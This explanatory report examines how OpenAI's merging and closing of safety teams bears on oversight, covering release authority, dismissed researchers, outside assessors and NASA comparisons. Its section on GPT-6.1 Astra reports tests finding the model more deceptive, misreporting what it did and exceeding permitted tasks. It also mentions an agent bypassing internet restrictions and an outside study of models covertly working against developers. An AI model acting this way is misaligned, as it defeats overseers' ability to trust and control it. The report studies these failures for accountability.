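Many executives left too. Business Insider counted 13 senior departures in 2026 by 21 August, and Malone's brought the total to 14. Fidji Simo, who had run the applications business, stepped back because of illness. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, left to start something new. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after eight months. One of Axios' unnamed sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, while The Next Web reported that the repeated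 changes had frustrated staff.

Heidecke and Achiam's exits therefore came during a general upheaval, though OpenAI may still have lost a disproportionate number of safety staff. Axios names seven people who left or stepped back that summer, and four of them worked on safety, ethics or the long-term effects of AI. That is a high proportion if such jobs are a small part of OpenAI's senior management, but the article isn't a fair sample, because Axios was picking out notable cases and named all four in a passage about departures from safety and alignment.

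### Other companies

Microsoft closed a similar team before OpenAI did. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team, who helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had once had about 30 people, but an earlier reorganisation had reduced it to about seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, but dismissed these people who worked directly with product teams. OpenAI, by contrast, has generally moved such work closer to the people building the models.

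Meta's change was more like OpenAI's. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. Google did something similar in April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said this would bring them closer to where the company builds its models.

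These cases make it less likely that OpenAI's changes are due only to its leaders' personalities. But they don't show that the changes are harmless, because all four companies have been competing to release AI products quickly. If competition pushes companies to cut safety work, several of them would likely cut it at about the same time.

Anthropic would be the most informative comparison, since former OpenAI employees founded it and it presents itself as focused on safety. Vallone and Schwarzer moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. The researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned publicly from Anthropic with a warning about the danger of AI. But it is unclear how often Anthropic closes or merges small teams, so we can't say whether OpenAI does so unusually often.

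### How much do three closures tell us?

Some commentators have drawn strong conclusions from a single closure. After OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, Lawfare wrote that the best explanation seemed to be that the company was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". A small calculation with invented figures helps show how far closures alone support such claims. Only the method is meant to apply to OpenAI.

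Suppose a company normally closes 30 per cent of its small teams over some period because leaders leave and priorities shift, regardless of what it thinks of their work. If it is deliberately cutting a kind of work, it closes 50 per cent of the teams doing that work. Suppose also that we start out thinking it equally likely that the company is or isn't cutting safety-related work, and then one safety-related team closes.

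Suppose that 100 of 200 companies are cutting such work, and that the team closes at 50 of those 100 and at 30 of the others. Of the 80 companies where the team closes, 50 are cutting the work, which is 62.5 per cent. One closure should therefore raise our estimate of the chance that a company is cutting the work from 50 to 62.5 per cent, which still leaves plenty of room for doubt.

Each closure is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, times as likely if the company is cutting the work as if it isn't. If three teams close independently, we multiply the three ratios and get about 4.63. Starting from even odds, the probability that the company is cutting the work is then 4.63/(1 + 4.63), or about 82 per cent. Someone who still thought the company was as committed as ever would need a good argument.

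But the closures may not be independent. One decision, such as an order to merge all small teams into large departments, could close all three. The closures would then count as one observation, and the probability would go back to 62.5 per cent.

We can also calculate the cases in between. Let *s* be the chance that a single decision settles the fate of all three teams, with the same 50 or 30 per cent chance of closure as before. Otherwise, the company decides on each team separately. The chance that all three close is then:

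- if the company is cutting the work: 0.5*s* + 0.125(1 − *s*)
- if it is not: 0.3*s* + 0.027(1 − *s*)

The figures 0.125 and 0.027 are 0.5 and 0.3 multiplied by themselves three times over. Starting again from even odds gives these results:

| Chance of a single shared decision | Probability that the company is cutting the work, after three closures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 71% |
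| 50% | 66% |
| 100% | 62.5% |

Even a small chance that the three closures shared a cause considerably weakens them as evidence that the company is cutting the work. At a company that isn't cutting the work, the probability of three separate closures is only 2.7 per cent. A single decision could more plausibly close all three teams, and would account for many of the cases in which such a company closes them all.

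A long-standing preference for large, integrated departments is a more plausible shared cause of the three changes at OpenAI than the popular explanations, which are the planned share sale and Altman's campaign against side quests. Chen used that argument for both Model Behavior and the safety teams. The dates don't fit the popular explanations very well. The "code red" memo came in December 2025, more than a year after OpenAI announced the end of AGI Readiness and about four months after Chen merged Model Behavior. A push to concentrate on ChatGPT at that point could have contributed to the closure of Mission Alignment, but it can't explain all three changes. They were also spread over about sixteen months and, as far as we know, had different immediate causes, so they are more independent than closures announced in a single memo would be.

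The result also depends on which changes we count. Model Behavior's researchers stayed together and gained better access to training, so their merger is poor evidence that OpenAI was cutting their work. Leaving out the merger reduces the independent figure from 82 to about 74 per cent.

Surviving teams should also count, though they seldom make the news. In the example, a team has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if the company is cutting its work and a 70 per cent chance if it isn't, so each survivor multiplies the odds of a cut by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If three safety-related teams closed and four survived, all independently, the probability that the company was cutting their work would be only about 55 per cent. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures because they don't have a complete list of OpenAI's small teams. Lists of closed teams leave out both survivors and new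 teams such as Strategic Futures.

None of this proves that OpenAI has kept its commitment to the work. With different invented figures, three closures could be much stronger evidence that it hasn't. For example, if the company closed only 10 per cent of its ordinary teams and 50 per cent of those whose work it was cutting, a single closure would raise the probability that it was cutting that team's work from 50 to 83 per cent. We would mainly need to know how often OpenAI closes comparable teams, and the examples from robotics, video and data centres suggest that it isn't rare.

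### What would be better evidence?

Evidence is stronger if we would often see it if OpenAI were cutting the work and seldom see it otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies lose most of the people in a line of research 80 per cent of the time when they are cutting it and 20 per cent of the time when they aren't. The loss would then be four times as likely if OpenAI were cutting the work, so seeing it once would raise the probability of a cut from 50 to 80 per cent, nearly as much as three independent closures would.

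The easiest place to start is to count how many of the people who did the work before a reorganisation are still doing it a year later, and how many others OpenAI has hired for it. Fortune (2024) named eight people besides Sutskever and Leike who had left the company's research on AGI safety, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that about half of the company's AGI safety researchers had left. These departures are more informative than the closure of Superalignment, because replacing people with that experience takes much longer than renaming a team.

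The list doesn't include new recruits. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI after leading a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, so the company was still hiring established safety researchers well after the departures that Fortune counted. We know the later jobs of only a few people from AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and a proper comparison would need everyone's.

Computing power is harder to observe, but it is excellent evidence of how much OpenAI supports technical research, because the company has to take it from other work. Superalignment was unusual in having a public target, but Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the computing power it was promised. If that is right, OpenAI was neglecting the work while the team still existed, which an organisation chart would not have shown. Computing power is also a useful measure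 for Model Behavior's successors, since they need to train and test models. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment probably needed little of it, so salaries, research budgets and time with executives would be better measures for work like theirs.

Publication counts are hard to interpret. If OpenAI published fewer papers on governing AI agents after AGI Readiness closed, it might have been doing less research or releasing less of it. Brundage and Cunningham both complained about limits on publication while their teams still existed. Comparing papers on the same subject before and after a change would help, as would checking whether any report results that are awkward for OpenAI. Mission Alignment published so little that we can't learn much about it this way.

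The most useful evidence would be a release that OpenAI changed because of the work. For example, someone might find a fault, the company might retrain the model, add a safeguard or delay the launch, and later tests would show whether the change helped. The slowdown of August 2026 counts against the idea that OpenAI now ignores catastrophic risk altogether. But The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so we can't use it to judge whether the July merger helped. The slowdown also doesn't show whether anyone took over the work of AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment, which was not mainly about testing models.

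Outsiders would need access to internal records to check most of this. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, the non-profit Cunningham had joined, much the same access to its offices, tools and systems as an employee has, but told its staff not to share model designs with them. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examined its safety systems from inside the company. According to METR, OpenAI made redactions in the findings that the researchers were free to share.

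## Who can delay or block a model when the teams change?

Safety researchers at OpenAI do not get a vote on a model's launch by virtue of their work, even if they find and document a serious fault. The main rules on who has a vote are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of its policy on catastrophic risks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August the company said it would revise the framework.

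### From the first test to the decision

The framework covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Every frontier model OpenAI plans to release goes through the procedure, as do major new agents that only its staff will use.

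Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. Staff first run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker may get around the refusals. Most of this work presumably falls to the research leaders for each risk, who report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report.

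The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which decides whether the model has reached one of two thresholds, High or Critical. A model with High cyber capability could, for instance, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One with Critical capability could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", which may include testing by outside experts.

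Staff also write a Safeguards Report for a model that reaches High. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a more limited release.

None of these options gives the group a veto, because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject all its recommendations. The framework's appendix on decision-making defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates. The group also tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it starts out somewhat in favour of releasing the model in some form.

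The written rules for Critical models are stricter. OpenAI has to protect such a model while still developing it, and the 2025 text calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of these rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met a higher security standard. Less than a month later, it released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI can therefore still release a model that reaches the highest threshold, but only under certain conditions.

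OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Even with these constraints, another company's decisions can affect how much protection the Safety Advisory Group is entitled to ask for.

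It is hard to tell how independent the group is. OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework in April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cited a spokesperson as saying the group had been working under Sandhini Agarwal, who left the company in July 2026. It is unclear who leads the group now, or how many members work for the executives whose models they review.

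Since August 2026, staff well below the chief executive have been able to stop a training run. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during training and testing, and the system alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This authority doesn't give them a say over whether the finished model goes on sale.

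### What the board can stop

The Safety and Security Committee sits above this process. In September 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that it would become a board oversight committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Altman had been a member but left when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Internetua, a Ukrainian news site relaying a September 2026 TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. The framework describes the committee's role as "oversight" of leadership's decisions. These descriptions are compatible if leadership normally decides and the committee can intervene.

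The committee's power also has some backing from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Such a company must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general allowed the change on certain conditions. The committee remains part of the foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may observe the company's board meetings.

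OpenAI closed Mission Alignment without having to answer to anyone outside the company, but closing this committee would break commitments to two state officials who can take the company to court. The committee's authority also extends beyond the framework's three kinds of catastrophic risk, so in principle it could stop a model because of how the model treats users.

In practice, the directors on the committee depend on staff to tell them what is wrong with a model. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the use of human feedback to train language models, should know what to ask them. He announced in September 2026 that he was joining the foundation's board and the committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable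 level. He thought outsiders should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is difficult to judge this way because it is unclear whether it has ever blocked or delayed a launch.

The Mission Advisory Council is the least understood of OpenAI's oversight bodies. In October 2026, three former employees addressed the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group as bodies with "oversight responsibility for safety". They had just left the company, so they were in a position to know that the council existed and had a role of this kind. But its members, powers and creation date are unknown. Its name resembles Mission Alignment's, but there is no evidence that it inherited that team's work.

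### What the three teams could decide

As far as the record shows, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Model Behavior never had any of the powers described above. At most, they could advise or warn the people who did. Closing or merging these teams may have deprived OpenAI of useful warnings, but it did not remove anyone's vote on a release.

Most of what the teams worked on also falls outside the Preparedness Framework. Flattery can do terrible harm to individual users and still fall far short of the framework's definition of severe harm. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing in part that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Finding such solutions was close to AGI Readiness's job, and OpenAI had closed that team six months earlier.

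After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI adopted release rules that cover its models' personality. It has no comparable rule on whether society is ready for a model, so an adviser who thinks society isn't ready has to persuade someone with authority to delay the release.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed in the laboratory

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and that it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. The tests also found that it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with anyone. For example, a programmer might ask such a model to repair one file and later discover that it had also changed several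 others without saying so.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, but also reports that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. The two results may be connected, because a model that keeps going when a task becomes hard has more opportunities to do something nobody authorised.

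Jain explained the decision to the Journal, saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. The fact that Jain explained it suggests that the safety systems group had considerable influence, but Jain may not have made the decision. Mia Glaese, Mark Chen or Altman could have made it instead, and the board's committee may have been involved. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the model, how OpenAI defined the bar, and whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway.

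The framework sets thresholds for three kinds of ability. Deception and exceeding permission are not among them, although the framework lists a model's tendency to undermine safeguards as a subject for further research. The decision fits better with the rules adopted after the GPT-4o episode, which name deception as a possible reason to block a launch. OpenAI has not publicly linked the decision to those rules, but they would require the same outcome.

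In this case, OpenAI gave up a planned launch after tests of the model's behaviour found a fault. There was no such evidence for the earlier reorganisations. This happened more than two months after Chen had put the safety teams under a research executive, so it was evidently still possible for them to stop a model after the merger.

However, the case was easier than it looks. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models because an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Another accident would have been extremely damaging. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so safety and commercial interests largely aligned. They had conflicted over the flattering version of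 GPT-4o, because users liked it. OpenAI also did not have to give up the model, which it planned to keep for further training.

### The three dismissals

Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs at about the same time. They soon wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and the two advisory bodies, which oversee releases, about the effect of the dismissals on their former colleagues. On 8 October they published the letter in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

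All three had worked on problems that OpenAI needed outsiders to examine. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni also took part. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to stop moving towards models whose reasoning people can't monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The last request bears directly on the dispute because they say OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

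OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private. They also said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken.

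The researchers' accounts are more specific. Korbak wrote, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without giving details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

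In their letter, the three also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits for such designs. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether any of them shared something else that OpenAI considered confidential.

Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. The researchers had publicly criticised the company for some time without losing their jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak called himself "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI does and said he was glad he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while still an employee, that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. A company determined to silence critics would probably have acted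 sooner. But Korbak and Balesni had just helped outsiders examine one of the worst incidents in OpenAI's history, and that help was potentially much more damaging to the company than a pessimistic post.

The main disputes are over whether Korbak or Balesni shared anything they shouldn't have, and why OpenAI dismissed all three. Only OpenAI knows what its investigation found, and it has not published the evidence or, as far as we know, given it to anyone independent. We also don't know whether the committee or either of the other two bodies has responded to the letter.

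Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang as saying that they were "not the first" to leave under suspicious circumstances. She didn't name the others, but Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported a similar case in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked with the team. In that case too, it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Two such cases in two and a half years make the worry understandable, but companies also fire people for real leaks.

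### Why protection matters more without a separate team

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from raising concerns. Employees who can't tell which conversations were treated as misconduct may speak up less. This does a company more harm when the people doing safety-related work are spread across teams with other priorities.

The head of a separate team can take the group's warning to executives as part of the job. When OpenAI divides the group, a researcher with the same worry may have to raise it alone with a manager who is responsible for finishing the model. If nobody else in the new team studies the same problem, the researcher may not know whether the worry is reasonable, but could ask a specialist at an outside organisation.

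OpenAI has some formal protections for employees. After a 2024 scandal over its exit agreements, it removed terms that had required silence from employees and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a suspected violation, and staff can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The right to ask for a summary especially helps people outside the safety teams, who can use it to check what the group advised. But OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information, and employees will use these rights only if they trust the company not to punish them.

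### The embedded assessors

Outside assessors don't depend on OpenAI for their careers in the same way. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study the safety of AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of the announcement, including these terms:

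| Assessor | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not found | Terms not found |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
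| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not found | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Assessors have considerable access by the industry's past standards. Depending on the work, they can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and speak to the people who built them. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. When three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer, they had six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

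Still, assessors have less access than employees do. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company must approve each member of an assessor's team and can choose which staff the team speaks to. Mowshowitz adds that assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's everyday discussion happens. An assessor would struggle to learn about a disagreement like the one over the flattering GPT-4o update unless OpenAI arranged a conversation with someone who knew about it.

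How much Apollo can publish depends on the details of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a failed test. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo could find no record of it, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

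METR had already encountered this problem in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on the informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report for confidential information, not for its conclusions about safety. METR (2026) said the review had not changed any of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

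The reported terms don't give any assessor the power to delay or block a release. Nor do any of the four assessments check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main function of an embedded evaluator. The closest to such a check is a follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce hope to carry out in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. If it goes ahead, Transluce might be able to answer some of the remaining questions about GPT-6.1 Astra, but the publication restrictions could prevent it from sharing the answers.

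The three dismissed researchers consider the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there, after Altman had made the promise publicly. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and hopes the pilots will lead to something better. The pilots' value will depend on whether the assessors publish findings that are inconvenient for OpenAI, and whether Jain or the board's committee acts on them.

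### Duties that OpenAI cannot reorganise away

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Other obligations are more binding and apply to the company whichever team does the work.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI's is called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Even if OpenAI replaced its whole safety department, it would still have to follow the framework or change it publicly.

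The California law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects what they tell the authorities or suitable people within the company, but not what they tell a non-profit such as METR. Conversations of that kind were central to the October dispute. Someone in Jain's group who tests models for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify for protection, but a personality researcher in post-training or someone studying AI's effects on society might not.

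OpenAI also uses the Frontier Governance Framework to summarise how it meets the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to assign responsibility for managing the most serious risks at every level, including to a body that oversees the work and to people in charge of each risk. The dispute over Preparedness left open who now forms an overall view of the risks. OpenAI can change who does this, but under the code it must make someone responsible.

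Courts may eventually play a more direct role. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. If a judge granted that request, OpenAI could not launch a new model until someone outside the company had checked its safety, even if Altman, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee all wanted to go ahead.

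## Does this work fare better in its own team or inside the teams that build models?

AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Model Behavior could not block a release, so their place in OpenAI mainly affected what they could find out, whom they could persuade and how safely they could disagree. Separate and embedded teams have nearly opposite strengths in these areas.

A researcher might suspect that a new version of ChatGPT encourages lonely people to talk to it instead of to their friends. In a separate team, she can study this even if nobody building the model has asked her to. Her manager has no launch date to meet, and her promotion doesn't depend on how many people use the product. But she may have to ask other teams for conversation data and computing power, and by the time she gets them, the model may be nearly finished. She then has to persuade the people in charge of the model to change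 their plans.

If she works in post-training instead, she can look for the reward signal behind the behaviour that worries her, try a different one and compare the results herself. Her colleagues know her and have reason to trust her technical judgement. But her manager chooses her projects and writes her performance review, and may have a target for daily use. If the behaviour also brings users back, her manager has a reason to assign her other work.

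In either team, she makes a difference only if she notices the fault, objects to it and gets someone to fix it. The table compares the two teams using invented numbers. The chance given for each step applies if the step before it succeeded, so multiplying the three gives the chance of a fix.

| Situation | Notices | Objects | Gets it fixed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team, fault that nobody wants | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |
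| Separate team, fault that nobody wants | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| Embedded team, fault that raises usage | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Separate team, fault that raises usage | 40% | 90% | 25% | 9% |
| Separate team able to hold the release, fault that raises usage | 40% | 90% | 90% | 32% |

With these numbers, embedding is much better for ordinary faults, such as a model losing track of a long conversation. When a fault raises usage, an embedded researcher usually keeps quiet, while a separate one usually objects but seldom gets her way. Independence helps much only when the team also has authority, as in the last row. The Next Web acknowledged this weakness of separate teams in its critical article about Preparedness, writing that a central team can become "the place where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on".

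### Interviews with AI ethics workers

Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of how technology companies put their ethical principles into practice. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI, some in dedicated teams and others in groups such as Trust and Safety. Four were machine learning staff with no ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

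The ethics workers mostly found engineers friendly and willing to help, but product managers controlled the time and money. Someone who wanted a better dataset or a fairness test might have to ask for part of a product's budget. Product teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, shortly before launch, when major changes were hardest to make.

Company targets made this worse. One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on user engagement, where he studied whether slowing the platform down would make it more responsible. He needed to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing the platform, and he never saw evidence that strong. The company had good figures for engagement, but its data systems did little to help anyone measure harm. OpenAI faced a similar imbalance with the flattering GPT-4o update, for which it had favourable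 user tests but no test for sycophancy.

The ethics workers had no authority, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided words like "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This argument can work well when a fault also makes the product worse, but it is weak against a harmful feature that users like.

Some product staff had little to do with the ethics teams. A director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that small teams couldn't audit every product. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

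Frequent reorganisations disrupted the relationships ethics workers depended on. The intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what the company had already tried. This complicates OpenAI's case for integration. Merging teams may bring researchers closer to the engineers, but another reorganisation a year later can undo much of the benefit.

The study does not compare separate teams with embedded ones, or measure whether either made products safer. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the sample may not be typical. The companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, a size OpenAI has only recently reached. Most of the examples concern fairness, and engineers may take a warning about biological weapons more seriously. The findings probably apply best to ChatGPT's personality,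 where the behaviour that worries the researchers can again raise usage figures.

Ali and colleagues do not conclude that companies should simply move ethics staff into product teams. Their interviewees wanted leaders to require early reviews and let ethics staff insist on changes before launch. A few described companies that assess every product at the start and send sensitive ones to a committee for approval. Those who had seen this mostly liked it, because the outcome depended less on one person's willingness to speak up.

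### NASA's dependent safety staff

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined why NASA's safety staff had not challenged the managers who thought the strike was harmless.

Part of the answer was that the safety offices depended largely on funding from the shuttle programme they oversaw. The programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy", so the experts' livelihoods depended on people they might need to criticise. At Johnson Space Center, one manager held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities. Kennedy Space Center had moved its safety staff into the directorate that prepared the shuttles, and the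 investigators worried that inspectors there would become too familiar with the work they checked. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff in the key meetings were largely silent.

This supports separate teams only in part, because the investigators also found that NASA's system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the shuttle's design. NASA had the weaknesses of both arrangements, because its safety staff also depended too much on the programme to challenge it.

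The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with much more power than an adviser. Its engineers would set the shuttle's technical standards, be the only people who could waive them, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme already worked similarly. The people in charge of its technical requirements were responsible for safety and did not answer to managers trying to meet a deadline.

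The investigators also admired the Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the US Air Force from the design stage onwards. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it could do its own analysis. Launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. Differences in the rockets and their operation may explain some of the gap, but it is still encouraging evidence for independent review by experts.

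OpenAI resembles NASA in that Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. But it is unclear how OpenAI funds its safety staff, or whether their budget depends on the teams whose models they test. No single person or office in NASA's shuttle programme was responsible for combining the risks of individual parts into an overall assessment. OpenAI may have a similar gap now that different people lead its work on each catastrophic risk.

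The comparison with NASA works less well for a chatbot's manner. Engineers can specify how much heat a panel must withstand and identify when someone waives that requirement, but it is much harder to specify how much praise is too much. OpenAI could also withdraw the GPT-4o update, whereas the shuttle's crew had no second chance. NASA's experience therefore applies more directly to models that could cause irreversible harm. Even there, the evidence comes from an investigation of a single disaster, and the investigators chose comparison programmes already known for their good safety records.

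### The three lines of defence

Many companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk into what they call three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would do each job at an AI company:

- **First line:** the researchers and product managers who build the models, and who also manage the risks
- **Second line:** risk managers, lawyers and other specialists who help the first line and challenge its decisions
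- **Third line:** internal auditors who check the other two and report to the board, not to management

In this scheme, the personality researchers in post-training belong to the first line. Embedding them there is acceptable as long as other people with enough knowledge and independence check the results.

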